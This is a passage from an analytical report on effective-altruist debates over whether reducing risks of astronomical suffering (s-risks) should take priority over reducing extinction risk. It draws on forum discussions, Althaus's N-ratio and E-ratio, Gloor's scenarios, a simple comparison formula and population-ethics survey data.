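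All this supports the second of the four claims about priority, that reducing s-risks deserves some resources. In the transcript, Daniel says that s-risks "warrant at least some attention", and that whether they should come first depends on a person's ethics and on the facts. He expects some people in the community to keep working mainly on extinction and others on s-risks. The talk's title suggested a stronger claim than the one he argued for.

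In *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering*, his colleagues Sotala and Gloor (2017) went further, arguing that s-risks are about as severe and probable as extinction risks and that work on them is comparably important. This is the third claim. But they also distinguished three kinds of bad outcome, only one of which a classical utilitarian would firmly reject. The examples in the table are for a future of 10²⁴ lives.

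| Outcome | Example | Classical utilitarian's view |
|---|---|---|
| Astronomical suffering | 1% of lives are miserable | Bad, but perhaps an acceptable price for many more happy lives |
| Net suffering | Most lives are miserable for a million years, but few are later | Bad, but perhaps acceptable for the same reason |
| Net suffering over all time | 60% of all lives are miserable | Never acceptable |

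To prove that s-risks deserve about as much effort as extinction on a symmetric view, Sotala and Gloor would have had to show that the last outcome is fairly likely, or that the others are much easier to prevent than extinction. They described many ways vast suffering could arise but did not estimate how likely any of the three outcomes was.

### The discussion on LessWrong

On 20 June 2017 Kaj Sotala posted a link to Daniel's talk on LessWrong, a forum whose members had been discussing AI risk for years. The post received 106 comments, according to the list of related posts in *Risks of astronomical suffering (s-risks)*. One reader, shaken by the talk, wrote that an s-risk could be more than a million times worse than extinction without being a million times less likely, and asked why everybody shouldn't therefore work on s-risks.

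He pictured the possible AIs as a landscape. Most of it is a flat plain of AIs that simply kill everyone. There is also a tall, narrow peak of AIs that would give humanity a wonderful future. Around the peak is a far deeper pit of AIs that have nearly the right goals but cause immense suffering. He said he would rather have the plain if humanity is more likely to fall into the pit than to reach the peak.

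When another reader remarked that negative utilitarian views had been around for a long time, Sotala replied that the article wasn't specifically negative utilitarian, since classical utilitarians also think astronomical suffering is bad, and people who aren't utilitarians can agree. He was right, but this shows only that nearly everyone has some reason to prevent such suffering. The case for putting s-risks first also relied on the worst futures being far worse than the best ones are good, and a classical utilitarian has no obvious reason to believe that.

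### Christiano's estimates

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, agreed that anyone who really thinks s-risks are a million times worse than extinction should work mainly on them. But he guessed that s-risks are about 100 times less probable, and that the available ways of reducing them are perhaps 10 times less effective.

If the risk of extinction is 10% and a million dollars can remove a thousandth of it, the money lowers the risk by 0.01 percentage points. On Christiano's estimates, the s-risk has a probability of 0.1% and the same money removes a ten-thousandth of it, or 0.00001 percentage points, which is a thousand times less. The s-risk would therefore have to be 1,000 times as bad as losing a good future to deserve equal effort. The table recalculates this threshold for some more optimistic estimates.

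| S-risk is less probable by a factor of | Threshold if work on it is equally effective | Threshold if work on it is 10 times less effective |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 20 |
| 10 | 10 | 100 |
| 100 | 100 | 1,000 |

A classical utilitarian comparing a happy future with a miserable one of equal size and intensity would put the badness at 1, which is below every threshold in the table, even the one that fits Daniel's claim about probability. Someone who put it at 50 would exceed some of the thresholds but still be far below Christiano's.

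His estimates were guesses, but he gave some reasons for them. He was thinking of optimized suffering, where someone arranges matter to produce as much suffering as possible. He thought few of the scenarios in the talk would lead to it, though conflict or causes no one has thought of might. The best direct intervention he could think of was to make civilisation less vulnerable to extortion, in which one side threatens to create suffering unless the other gives in. But he thought this was much less urgent than making AI systems share human goals.

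Daniel's higher probability also covered accidental suffering, which would probably be less intense, so that probability shouldn't be combined with the extreme badness Christiano had in mind. Gloor, who also joined the discussion, agreed that most of the suffering in the pit would be accidental and far from optimized, though still extremely bad compared with anything that exists today.

### Average ratios

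Christiano also doubted the figure of a million. Suppose that the worst future contains suffering of size 1,000,000, and that you think the best future is equally likely to contain happiness of size 1 or 1,000,000.

| | If happiness is small | If happiness is large | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size of suffering | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Size of happiness | 1 | 1,000,000 | about 500,000 |
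| Suffering divided by happiness | 1,000,000 | 1 | about 500,000 |

Average suffering is only about twice average happiness, and this is the comparison that matters when choosing what to do. Making the worst future one percentage point less likely is worth 10,000 units, while making the best future one percentage point more likely is worth about 5,000 units on average, so the first option is twice as good. The average of the two ratios is about 500,000, but this does not mean that suffering is expected to be 500,000 times as important.

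The average ratio is so high because of the case in which happiness is small, but nearly all the happiness at stake is in the other case. With Christiano's threshold of 1,000, the mistake reverses the conclusion. A ratio of 500,000 would make work on s-risks 500 times as valuable as work on extinction, whereas a ratio of 2 makes it 1/500 as valuable.

But the answer depends on whether happiness or suffering is held fixed. If happiness has size 1 in both cases and suffering might be 1 or 1,000,000, the ratios are the same as before, but average suffering is now about 500,000 times average happiness.

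Tomasik discusses this problem in *Two envelopes problem for brain size and moral uncertainty*, on Reducing Suffering. If the uncertainty is about facts, such as how many happy minds a galaxy could support, we can measure every possibility on a single scale and the problem goes away. If it is about morality, there may be no common scale. Tomasik imagines Jim, who has a good childhood but develops cancer at 23 and dies after months of pain. A traditional utilitarian values Jim's happiness at +10 and his suffering at −1. A weak negative utilitarian thinks the suffering outweighs the happiness by ten to one, which we can write as +10 and −100 or as +0.1 and −1. If we give each theory a 50% chance of being right, Jim's life has an average value of −40.5 with the first pair and +4.05 with the second, even though both pairs express the same negative utilitarian view.

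A later essay, *Solution to the two envelopes problem for moral weights*, proposes using our own experiences to set the scale when comparing the welfare of different animals. This may help with comparisons between species, but people can feel the same pain and still disagree about how much it matters morally. Christiano was right that a chance of an enormous ratio does not justify acting as if the ratio were enormous, but for someone whose doubts are moral, that doesn't mean the correct ratio is about 2.

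### Could happiness be as easy to produce as pain?

How much happiness the future could contain is at least partly a factual question. Carl Shulman, whose work Christiano cited, discussed it in a March 2012 blog post. According to the EA Forum's *Hedonium*, Shulman used "hedonium" and "dolorium" for resources arranged to produce as much pleasure or pain, respectively, as possible. Knutsson, who criticised the post in 2017, quotes Shulman's default expectation that the best hardware of each kind would produce equal amounts of pleasure and pain from the same energy.

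It is much easier today to torture somebody than to make them blissfully happy. Shulman gave an evolutionary explanation in the LessWrong discussion. An animal that found an easy source of pleasure might neglect food and offspring, so evolution has limited such shortcuts. Food is less enjoyable on a full stomach, for example, and games become boring. Animals don't seek easy ways to hurt themselves, so there was less selection pressure to make pain difficult to produce. Shulman thought that someone with precise control over a nervous system, or a digital copy of one, could make pleasures so intense that people would accept a second of the worst pain in return for about a second of pleasure.

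Christiano added that animals often prefer to go on living despite the possibility of extreme pain. People with suffering-focused views tend to explain this preference away as a product of evolution, but he argued that our horror of intense suffering is also a product of evolution.

If Shulman is right, a little goodwill could have a large effect. If future civilisations spend 1% of their resources on hedonium and 0.1% on dolorium, they will produce ten times as much pleasure as pain, unless pain is more efficient to produce. Sotala and Gloor thought this argument made a future with more suffering than happiness less likely, unless a single uncaring power prevented anyone from creating hedonium. But they also noted that someone might create optimised suffering to extort people who care about it.

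Christiano put the chance that good things can be produced as efficiently as bad ones at more than 25%. If the chance is 25% and happiness is otherwise negligible, average suffering is about four times average happiness. The ratio would reach Christiano's threshold of 1,000 only if the chance were below about one in a thousand, and few people could be that confident about technology that nobody has built.

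The reader who had been shaken by the talk replied that human values include much more than pleasure. Many people want freedom, friendship and contact with the real world, whereas pain alone is enough to make a life terrible. David Althaus similarly argued that a very good future has to avoid physical pain, boredom, loneliness, injustice and much else, while a single failure may be enough for a very bad one. If five such conditions each had an independent 80% chance of being met, the chance of meeting all five would be only 33%. Althaus acknowledged that an AI with the right goals could meet all the conditions together, but thought that many things had to go right to give it those goals.

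This objection matters most to pluralists. Someone who sees little value in a galaxy full of machines feeling pleasure, but is horrified by one full of machines feeling pain, will not think the two equally important just because they use the same energy. But Wei Dai, another participant, pointed out that the best outcome would not contain less value just because it is harder to achieve. Friendship and freedom may be complicated to arrange but need little extra matter or energy. Althaus's argument is therefore stronger as a reason to think good futures are less likely than as a reason to think the best future would contain less value than the worst would contain suffering.

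Knutsson's main objection was more basic. He asked whether it takes more energy to produce a unit of fear or a unit of pride, which no one can answer without knowing what the units are. He thought Shulman's comparison had the same problem. Even if the units made sense, hardware that produced pain might be cheaper to design and build, which Shulman's comparison of running costs left out. Pain could also be more intense than pleasure even if the totals were equal.

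Magnus Vinding's *Reply to the evolutionary asymmetry objection* (Center for Reducing Suffering, 2022) discusses the possibility that people mainly want to satisfy needs, so that no pleasure lies beyond perfect contentment. The prospect of engineering greater pleasures will not persuade someone who believes this, but they already hold one of the suffering-focused views that Gloor described in 2016.

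Gloor found Shulman's argument entirely unconvincing, but said that for people who are convinced by it, extinction is probably still the more important risk, mainly because more futures will be optimized for good outcomes than for bad ones. He was confident in prioritizing s-risks only under values that give reducing suffering much more weight than promoting happiness, and he didn't expect everyone who agreed that s-risks are bad to make them their priority. This was a significant concession from someone who had co-written two papers presenting s-risks as a concern for many value systems.

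### Christiano's compromise

Christiano thought that research to understand s-risks and look for new interventions was much more promising than any known direct intervention. He said this research was probably worth some resources even for someone who weighs suffering and pleasure in the usual way.

On the numbers alone, the comparison is close. If average suffering is four times average happiness and the threshold is 1,000, research matches work on extinction only if it does 250 times as much good per dollar as the known direct interventions. The first few researchers in a neglected field might achieve that, but a large programme probably would not.

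Christiano also gave a reason based on incentives. If only people with suffering-focused views do this research, anyone who wants more of it has a reason to spread those views. Christiano thought their spread would be relatively bad for people with ordinary views, who could weaken this incentive by doing some of the research themselves. This gives a classical utilitarian a reason to fund work on s-risks even if she thinks it does slightly less good than her other options. The reason is weak, though, if few people would change their minds about ethics anyway.

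He also proposed a compromise, similar to the moral trades Ord had described. Everyone would spend a little time on s-risks and take the easiest opportunities to reduce them. In return, suffering-focused effective altruists would do fewer things that tended to lead to the world's destruction. Sotala accepted, joking that he agreed not to destroy the world.

How much the suffering-focused side would give up depends on whether humanity's survival would increase suffering elsewhere. A threat to create suffering works only on someone who cares about suffering, so a civilisation that hates suffering might attract such threats. It would also use its influence to prevent suffering. Christiano guessed that mature civilisations of this kind reduce s-risks on balance, though elsewhere in the discussion he said that this was not at all clear. If he is right, people who care mainly about suffering have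 their own reason to want humanity to survive and mature.

In his answer, Gloor agreed that people with suffering-focused views have a reason to get others to think about their values now, at least roughly enough to decide whether preventing s-risks should come first. People who think a bad future is unlikely to be much worse than a good future is good have the opposite incentive, since they will want everyone to put off firm positions on population ethics and leave time for deeper reflection. Gloor thought that putting off these positions had an advantage for cooperation, because everyone could then work on safe AI that helps people reflect, whatever they expected to conclude. But the shared project would then be AI safety rather than research on s-risks, and someone who fears that narrowly failing to build safe AI could be especially bad would still want to know what happens in that case.

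## 2018: When a symmetric view favours reducing suffering risks

In Althaus and Gloor's 2016 lottery, the value of humanity's survival depends on how much more good than bad someone expects and how much extra weight they give to the bad. In 2018, Althaus defined these two quantities more carefully and asked how to measure them, while Gloor worked out which priorities follow from different moral views. Their combined work implies that someone who gives suffering no extra weight can still put s-risks first if they are pessimistic enough about the future.

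### The N-ratio and the E-ratio

Althaus (2018), in *Descriptive Population Ethics and Its Relevance for Cause Prioritization*, gives examples of both ratios. Someone with an N-ratio of 100:1 believes that reducing bads is a hundred times as important as increasing goods, and someone with an N-ratio of 1:1 thinks the two are equally important. Someone with an E-ratio of 1000:1 expects the future to contain a thousand times as much good as bad. Althaus inverts both ratios in his opening summary, but his examples fit the definitions in his main text.

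The further someone's E-ratio exceeds her N-ratio, the more she should favour preventing extinction. If her N-ratio is higher, she should favour reducing s-risks or improving the future in some other way. Althaus called this reasoning simplistic because it leaves out cost, neglectedness and moral trade. He also noted that a person with a high E-ratio and a low N-ratio might do better to raise the probability of the very best futures than to prevent extinction.

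An E-ratio depends on what someone values as well as what they expect to happen. Althaus imagines a utilitarian who cares about pleasure and an AI that wants many paperclips and few spam emails. Both may expect the same future, with a thousand times as much pleasure as suffering and ten times as many spam emails as paperclips. The utilitarian's E-ratio is then 1000:1 and the AI's is 1:10. Human values overlap far more than these two sets do, but a pluralist who sees little value in machines feeling pleasure could still have a much lower E-ratio than a classical utilitarian with the same forecast.

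To estimate people's N-ratios, Althaus proposed asking them to imagine a new world where 100 people suffer extremely and X people live in a kind and intelligent utopia, and to give the smallest X for which they would want to create that world. An answer of 10,000 means 100 happy people for each one who suffers.

One question would not be enough to measure a person's N-ratio. Althaus gives the example of Anna, who would accept a minute of torture only in return for many years of flourishing, but would accept a week of depression for a single good hour. Her N-ratio looks high in the first case and low in the second. Althaus therefore suggested giving a few hundred effective altruists about thirty such dilemmas and checking whether the people who gave the highest answers to some also gave the highest answers to the rest. If they didn't, a single N-ratio would describe a person's values poorly.

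Some people might answer "infinite", as would anyone who accepted the conclusion Mogensen derived about tortured lives. No finite N-ratio can represent that view. Althaus thought that someone who answered "infinite" to twenty dilemmas and around a billion to the other ten should prioritize s-risks unless she was unreasonably optimistic. He accepted that many people would be making up their numbers, but thought this was often better than making up the whole decision.

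### Gloor's four scenarios

Gloor called a moral view downside-focused if, given what we know about the world, it mainly recommends making bad things less likely. Upside-focused views mainly recommend securing very good futures. A symmetric view is upside-focused if the amount of happiness people can create is larger than the amount of suffering they can prevent, and downside-focused if the reverse is true.

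He illustrated the difference with four scenarios that all last equally long.

| Scenario | What happens |
|---|---|
| Business as usual | Life goes on as it is now, with poverty, illness and factory farms, and only on Earth |
| Astronomical suffering | Space settlement creates a vast population with almost no happiness, in which 90% suffer moderately and 10% severely |
| Small paradise | Everyone on Earth is extremely happy and nobody suffers |
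| Astronomical paradise | The same paradise extends across many galaxies |

The choice of priority depends on how far apart the scenarios are in value. The largest gap is between astronomical suffering and everything else on a downside-focused view, and between the small paradise and the astronomical one on an upside-focused view. For a classical utilitarian, both gaps are enormous, and they are about equal if the suffering is as intense as the happiness. Her priority then depends on how likely the scenarios are and how easily she can change those probabilities.

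Gloor imagined that business as usual and astronomical suffering each had a 10% chance. One project would turn every business-as-usual future into a small paradise, and another would lower the chance of astronomical suffering by one percentage point. The second would prevent far more suffering, because all the suffering on one planet is tiny compared with suffering on the scale of galaxies. He therefore advised people with downside-focused views to work against dystopia rather than for utopia, though they should hope for utopia too.

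A flawed paradise, in which 1% of lives are miserable, ranks close to the astronomical paradise on an upside-focused view. On a weakly downside-focused view it is about as good as business as usual, and on a strongly downside-focused view it ranks far below business as usual, in the direction of astronomical suffering.

He estimated that a near-ideal future, with almost as much happiness as possible and perhaps a little suffering, is about 40 times less likely than the wide range of futures in which space settlement produces much less happiness. His first guess was about 100 times, but he lowered it because other people were more hopeful. He said he might raise the chance of some kind of utopia, given space settlement, to perhaps 10% if, for example, many countries banned factory farming within a few decades or the leading powers reached a far-reaching agreement on AI.

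Gloor thought that most futures would contain a mixture of good and bad, and that futures with astronomical suffering were also very rare, so his estimate does not mean that he expected 40 times as much bad as good. To see what it implies for the E-ratio, suppose that the near-ideal future contains 100 units of happiness and no suffering, and that each of the 40 others contains equal amounts of both.

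| Happiness and suffering in each of the other 40 futures | Total happiness | Total suffering | E-ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 units of each | 104 | 4 | 26 |
| 1 unit of each | 140 | 40 | 3.5 |
| 10 units of each | 500 | 400 | 1.25 |

The same estimate of 40 to 1 can support strong optimism or hardly any, depending on how much happiness a near-ideal future would contain. If it would contain a thousand times as much as an ordinary future, then even a small chance of it contributes most of the expected good. Gloor thought that classical utilitarians were right, given their values, to be optimistic about the future. But he noted that if utopia is fragile and dystopia can take many forms, the average future with space settlement looks worse, which could move an upside-focused view towards the downside-focused group.

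### A test with numbers

Althaus and Gloor gave no formula for comparing the two kinds of work. The deliberately simple one below was added for this report.

Let B be the amount of bad we should expect in the future if humanity survives. The amount of good is then E × B. If each unit of bad counts N times as much as a unit of good, the future is worth B × (E − N). Let P be the chance of survival. Work on extinction that raises this chance by δ adds δ × B × (E − N). Work on s-risks that removes a fraction ε of expected suffering helps only if humanity survives, so it adds P × ε × N × B. The s-risk work does more good if

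ε > (δ / P) × (E / N − 1)

B has dropped out. The size of the future makes both kinds of work more valuable, but doesn't favour either.

Suppose that the chance of survival is 80% and that a project could raise it by 0.1 percentage points, so P = 0.8 and δ = 0.001. If the E-ratio is 100, a rival project on s-risks has to remove more than 12% of all expected suffering when the N-ratio is 1, but just over 0.125% when the N-ratio is 50. The table gives the threshold for some other combinations.

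| E-ratio | N = 1 | N = 10 | N = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | impossible (125%) | 12.4% | 2.4% |
| 100 | 12.4% | 1.1% | 0.125% |
| 10 | 1.1% | 0 | survival is bad |
| 2 | 0.125% | survival is bad | survival is bad |

Only E divided by N affects the result, so a classical utilitarian who expects twice as much good as bad has the same threshold, 0.125%, as someone who expects a hundred times as much good as bad but gives suffering fifty times the weight. Pessimism about the future can therefore have the same effect as an asymmetric value judgement. At an E-ratio of 2, the classical utilitarian still expects the future to be good on balance and wants humanity to survive, but s-risk work has only a low threshold to pass.

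Optimism about the future weakens the case for reducing suffering risks. Some prominent effective altruists had privately reported an E-ratio of a million. At that ratio, even removing all future suffering would do less good than the extinction project unless the N-ratio were above about 1,250.

The extinction project in the example removes one two-hundredth of the 20% extinction risk. For a classical utilitarian to favour the s-risk project, it would have to remove about 25 times as large a share of its own problem at an E-ratio of 100, but only a quarter as large a share at an E-ratio of 2. Suppose that conflict between AI systems accounts for 5% of expected suffering and that a project could prevent a tenth of it. The project would then remove 0.5% of expected suffering, which is enough if the E-ratio is below 5.

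The formula assumes that nothing replaces the suffering. If the project instead replaces it with an equal amount of happiness, the threshold falls by half, to 6.2%, for a classical utilitarian with an E-ratio of 100, but hardly changes for someone with an N-ratio of 50. This second assumption matches the earlier example of a future with 99% happy and 1% miserable lives, in which one point of extinction risk was worth 49 points of s-risk on a symmetric view.

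Real projects also don't divide neatly into two kinds. In the *Discussion Thread* (2025) of a debate week on the EA Forum, Peter Wildeford pointed out that much policy work on global catastrophes addresses many threats besides extinction. Gloor had earlier estimated that a large nuclear war or engineered pandemic had about an 80 to 93% chance of only delaying space settlement, because survivors would eventually rebuild. If so, a project has to reduce the chance of such a catastrophe by 0.5 to 1.4 percentage points to raise the chance of long-term survival by the 0.1 points in the example. The project would save many lives whether or not survivors would have rebuilt, and might leave a more stable world, but most of its benefit for the long-term future would come from improving that future rather than securing it.

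Work on AI can affect both sides of the formula. Gloor expected an AI with the wrong goals to settle space anyway, possibly creating suffering minds as tools or in simulations, so making AI share human goals could prevent both extinction and suffering. But he also worried about near misses, such as an AI meant to create as many happy minds as possible that misunderstood happiness and might create vast numbers of suffering minds instead. He judged alignment work roughly neutral or slightly positive for downside-focused views when people do it without thinking about such failures, and strongly positive when they take care to avoid them.

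### Does "downside-focused" mix up values and forecasts?

A reader who discussed the terms with Gloor found them confusing. Someone might focus on preventing bad things because she is a strict negative utilitarian, because she gives suffering somewhat more weight, or because she is a classical utilitarian who thinks suffering is easier to reduce. The reader argued that these people disagree about too much to form a useful group. A strict negative utilitarian might want to end the world, while the other two might want humanity to settle the stars. The person who gives suffering slightly more weight will nearly always agree with the classical utilitarian about which outcomes are better, so it seemed odd to group her with someone who cares only about suffering.

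Gloor replied that he had included the forecasts on purpose. He was interested in what people should do, and thought that most moral views recommend one of two sets of projects for the long-term future. Which set a view recommends depends partly on how optimistic we should be about that future. If we had reason to expect a very bad future and no realistic way to fill it with happiness, classical utilitarianism would be downside-focused too.

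On his own forecast, a symmetric view did not favour reducing suffering risks. He put the dividing line between upside-focused and downside-focused views very roughly at an N-ratio of 100, comparing extreme suffering with the greatest possible happiness, and mentioned 1,000 as a more cautious figure. Most people who give suffering only slightly more weight than happiness would therefore be upside-focused. He said that anyone who wanted classical utilitarians to stop working to prevent extinction because the future looked so bad would have to explain why many well-informed people disagreed. He also warned that two people who both think creating happiness is a tenth as important as reducing suffering, but disagree about the future, should not sabotage each other's work.

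His reply gives a limited justification for using the label to sort projects. With an E-ratio of 100, people with N-ratios of 90 and 1,000 will both probably choose s-risk work, but they can't agree on a policy on humanity's survival, because the first thinks that preventing extinction does some good and the second thinks it does harm. The label is also a poor guide to how many people hold suffering-focused values, because it can apply to someone who has simply become more pessimistic about the future.

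Keeping E and N separate avoids both problems. It also shows whether evidence could settle a disagreement. Two classical utilitarians who disagree about s-risks can look for evidence about technology, politics and the treatment of animals. But if two people have the same forecast and different N-ratios, such evidence won't resolve their disagreement.

### What surveys have found

Most people are not classical utilitarians, so it would be useful to know their N-ratios. *Population ethical intuitions* (Caviola, Althaus and colleagues, 2022) reports nine experiments with 5,776 participants. In the first, 474 Americans imagined a world of 1,000 people, some of whom felt as if they were falling in love and the rest as if they were being tortured. On average, participants said 76% would have to be happy for the world to be better than nothing, or about three happy people for each unhappy one. People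 who considered the happy and unhappy parts of a single life gave almost the same answer, 75%.

Torture may be more intense than falling in love, so the answers don't necessarily show that people give suffering extra moral weight. Caviola and colleagues therefore asked another 278 people about mild happiness and unhappiness that were equally intense, and told them that a typical person would regard an hour of each as neutral overall. The average answer for a population fell to 62%, or about 1.6 happy people for every unhappy one. More than a third answered 50% or 51%, as a classical utilitarian would.

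These figures change priorities less than one might expect. With an E-ratio of 100 and the other numbers as before, an N-ratio of 1.5 lowers the threshold from 12.4% to 8.2%, and an N-ratio of 3 lowers it to 4.0%. Ordinary people's extra concern for suffering, as measured here, would put s-risks first only if they were also fairly pessimistic. At an E-ratio of 10, an N-ratio of 3 gives a threshold of only 0.3%.

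A further experiment casts doubt on whether the answers measure N-ratios at all. In it, 356 people received a scale from −100, the worst suffering imaginable, to +100, the greatest bliss imaginable, with very mild states at −1 and +1. Each considered one of four combinations. The last two columns assume that people took the scale's numbers literally.

| Happy people | Unhappy people | Average share who must be happy | Classical utilitarian's answer | Implied N-ratio |
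|---|---|---|---|---|
| extremely happy | extremely unhappy | 72% | just over 50% | 2.6 |
| mildly happy | mildly unhappy | 65% | just over 50% | 1.8 |
| mildly happy | extremely unhappy | 82% | just over 99% | 0.05 |
| extremely happy | mildly unhappy | 62% | about 1% | about 160 |

The implied N-ratio varies by a factor of more than 3,000, so either side could find a row that supports its case. Participants probably chose a comfortable majority of happy people and adjusted it a little for intensity. Taken literally, their answers imply that 18% of people could suffer the worst agony imaginable if the other 82% felt very slightly good, but that bliss for half the population could not make up for mild unhappiness in the other half.

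The results also depended on the question. When 157 people considered adding one person to a world of a million others with neutral lives, they rated adding an extremely happy person about as good as adding an extremely unhappy person was bad (averages of 5.06 and 3.08 on a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 meant no difference). In a second version, 369 people imagined either an empty world or one of ten billion people, and their ratings were also symmetric. Participants therefore rejected the Asymmetry, the view that adding a happy person is at best neutral.

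MacAskill cited this symmetric result in a discussion of whether it is good to make happy people. *Critique of MacAskill’s “Is It Good to Make Happy People?”* objects that his summary was accurate for only one question in the survey, and points to popular support for significant asymmetries. The result also may not be very robust. Stijn Bruers, who evaluated the survey paper for The Unjournal, had only weak confidence in this finding because he expected people's answers to depend on which other populations they could choose.

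The clearest asymmetry appeared when populations were large. Caviola and colleagues asked 789 people to choose between two civilizations that would last for millions of years, one ten times the size of the other. When everyone was happy, participants preferred 10,000 people to 1,000, but they slightly preferred one billion to ten billion. When everyone was unhappy, they always preferred the smaller civilization, and this preference was stronger for larger populations.

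Center for Reducing Suffering's *Popular views of population ethics imply a priority on preventing worst-case outcomes* infers from this that people care more about preventing a huge miserable population than about creating a huge happy one, and that truly representative democracies would therefore give the first aim a higher priority. This is a prediction about such democracies, not a claim that they would be right. The result fits the view that each extra happy life matters less than the one before. But participants also became less keen on larger populations when all the lives were neutral, by nearly as much as when they were happy. Some mentioned crowding, although the instructions had ruled it out. A general dislike of very large populations probably explains part of the result, though the asymmetry remained after Caviola and colleagues adjusted for it. The largest population in the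 experiment was ten billion, far fewer than the 10²⁴ lives in longtermist estimates.

Other surveys have found much stronger concern about suffering. Center for Reducing Suffering cites three:

- In a pilot for the same research, 172 people said how many happy people a new world would need before they would push a button to create it. The answer was about 100 for each unhappy person.
- Tomasik asked 99 people whether they would accept a minute of extreme suffering in return for extra years of happy life. About 45% said that no number of years would be enough.
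- The Future of Life Institute, which works on risks from advanced technology, asked 14,866 people what a future civilization should aim for. About a third put minimizing suffering first, more than chose any other goal.

The pilot's ratio would meet Gloor's dividing line, but people may set a higher standard for pushing the button than for judging a world worth having, because causing someone's torture feels different from evaluating a world that contains it. Caviola and colleagues also found in preliminary work that a question's wording could greatly change the ratio. The Future of Life Institute's question did not ask about trade-offs, so someone could prioritise reducing suffering and still have an N-ratio close to 1.

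A deeper problem with asking comfortable people about agony is that they might answer differently under torture. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Tradeoffs between good and bad parts of lives* notes this and proposes asking past victims of torture what they think. People may also fail to imagine the greatest possible happiness, which nobody has experienced. And many intuitions don't survive much reflection. In another of the experiments, participants considered a world of 1,000 people in terrible suffering and tended to favour adding 1,000 more who suffered terribly but slightly less, because this raised the average welfare. The preference was somewhat weaker among those told to think carefully.

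The surveys therefore suggest that many people give suffering somewhat more weight than happiness, though a large minority do not. They don't reliably show whether a typical N-ratio is nearer 2 or 100, the range where the ratio matters most for choosing between reducing s-risks and reducing extinction risk.

### How good should we expect the future to be?

The E-ratio is just as uncertain. People who debate the value of the future usually ask whether it is positive, but the answer doesn't settle which of the two kinds of work to favour. On a symmetric view, the future has positive expected value at any E-ratio above 1, but the s-risk threshold in the example rises from 0.125% at a ratio of 2 to 12.4% at a ratio of 100.

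In *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive*, Brauner and Grosse-Holz start from the premise that a future with humanity could be better or worse than one without it, and argue that reducing extinction risk is good in expectation. If they are right, a classical utilitarian has a reason to prevent extinction, but she can still have a stronger reason to reduce s-risks. One participant in the *Discussion Thread* said that the value of the future seemed positive "but not robustly", which is easily compatible with prioritising s-risks.

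*Axiological Cluelessness* (2025) raises a more radical doubt about well-known arguments for preventing extinction, which assume that lives will be good on average for between 100 million and 10 billion years. Economic forecasts become unreliable within about a decade, and the political scientist Philip Tetlock found that the accuracy of experts' political predictions fell towards chance after five years. The paper argues that if we know nothing about the distant future, we should consider good and bad futures equally likely and equally large, so their values cancel out. Preventing extinction would still save the people alive at the time, but would be less cost-effective than certain global health charities.

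Complete ignorance about the distant future would give an E-ratio of 1, making the value of survival zero. A classical utilitarian would then prefer any s-risk work that reliably reduced suffering, however slightly. But the same ignorance would make it impossible to tell whether a project on s-risks would reduce suffering or increase it.

The conclusion also depends on an exact balance. If a good future has a 51% chance and an equally large bad one a 49% chance, the expected value of survival is 2% of the value of a good future, or 2 × 10²² lives if the future contains 10²⁴. With even this slight optimism, preventing extinction again looks far better than health charities, but it doesn't regain its advantage over work on s-risks, because the E-ratio is only 1.04 and the threshold about 0.005%.

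MacAskill (2026), in *Supplement*, compares the future we should expect with the best one we could achieve. He multiplies the chance of surviving this century without losing nearly all value by "Flourishing", the expected value of the future if we do. Extinction has a value of 0 and the best feasible future a value of 1, and he assumes that Flourishing is positive. With his illustrative figures of 80% for survival and 10% for Flourishing, raising Flourishing by one percentage point is worth eight times as much as raising the chance of survival by one point. Forethought's *Better Futures* similarly concludes that there is more room to improve the future through Flourishing than through survival.

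This argument supports improving the future on views that don't give suffering special weight, but most of the possible improvement may have little to do with suffering. If Flourishing is 10% and the E-ratio is 100, removing all suffering would raise Flourishing only to about 10.1% on a symmetric view, because nearly all the rest of the gap is missing happiness. If the E-ratio is 2, removing all suffering would raise Flourishing to 20%. Someone can therefore accept MacAskill's figures and still think s-risks are either a small or a large part of the problem.

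Two of his other arguments help the case for s-risk work more directly, because they lower the value of preventing extinction. One is that another civilization might replace ours. MacAskill thinks it is more likely than not that other animals on Earth would eventually develop a civilization if only humans died out, and that there is about an even chance that aliens would settle our part of space if nobody from Earth did. If another civilization had a 50% chance of creating a future as good as ours, preventing extinction would be worth half as much, and the threshold for a classical utilitarian with an E-ratio of 100 would fall from 12.4% to 6.2%.

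The other argument is that the worlds we save from catastrophe may be worse than average. MacAskill imagines that our world is equally likely to be well run, with Flourishing at 19% and a 2% risk of catastrophe, or badly run, with Flourishing at 1% and a 38% risk. Before we know which, we should expect Flourishing of 10%. But if we learn that our work prevented a catastrophe, there is a 95% chance that we are in the badly run world, and expected Flourishing falls to 1.9%. On those figures, the 12.4% threshold becomes about 2.4%, or 1.2% if we also allow for a replacement civilization. The 1.2% threshold is about the same as for somebody who ignores both arguments and expects ten times as much good as bad.

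The correlation could also go the other way. MacAskill notes that if computers can do far more with the same resources than we realise, a dangerous AI may arrive sooner, but a good future could also contain much more value. A world saved from that AI would then be better than average. He thinks the first argument is probably stronger, but calls the question debatable.

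## 2018 to 2023: The argument from moral uncertainty

Many people are unsure how much weight suffering deserves. Someone may find a symmetric view most plausible and still think there is a one in five chance that a suffering-focused view is right. In 2018 Gloor argued that this uncertainty is a reason to take s-risks seriously, and DiGiovanni restated the argument in 2023.

People disagree about what would make the future good. Some want as many happy lives as possible, while others care more about knowledge, nature or the survival of their own culture. But nearly all think it would be terrible if vast numbers of beings lived in agony. DiGiovanni points out that, on several approaches to moral uncertainty, the right choice may be an act that is good on a wide range of plausible views rather than the act that is best on the most likely view. Reducing s-risks could then be the best option even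 for someone whose own moral view gives it a lower priority. DiGiovanni adds that this reasoning arguably favours improving future lives over increasing their number.

Gloor described the portfolio effective altruists should choose if they were completely unsure between upside-focused and downside-focused views. It would contain many projects that do good on both views, and mostly avoid projects that do harm on one unless they do much more good on the other. His candidates included AI safety, AI policy, international cooperation, concern for non-human minds and better decision-making in institutions. He was more doubtful about preventing extinction from causes other than AI, because survival makes space settlement and its s-risks more likely, but he would include such work if its benefits on upside-focused views were large enough.

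In an appendix to *Descriptive Population Ethics and Its Relevance for Cause Prioritization*, Althaus offers a conjecture that supports the argument. He finds it plausible that, among all the futures that differ in important ways, those that at least 99.5% of people would agree are extremely bad far outnumber those that at least 99.5% would agree are extremely good. The number of extremely good futures that meet this threshold might even be close to zero, unless people first had a long time to reflect.

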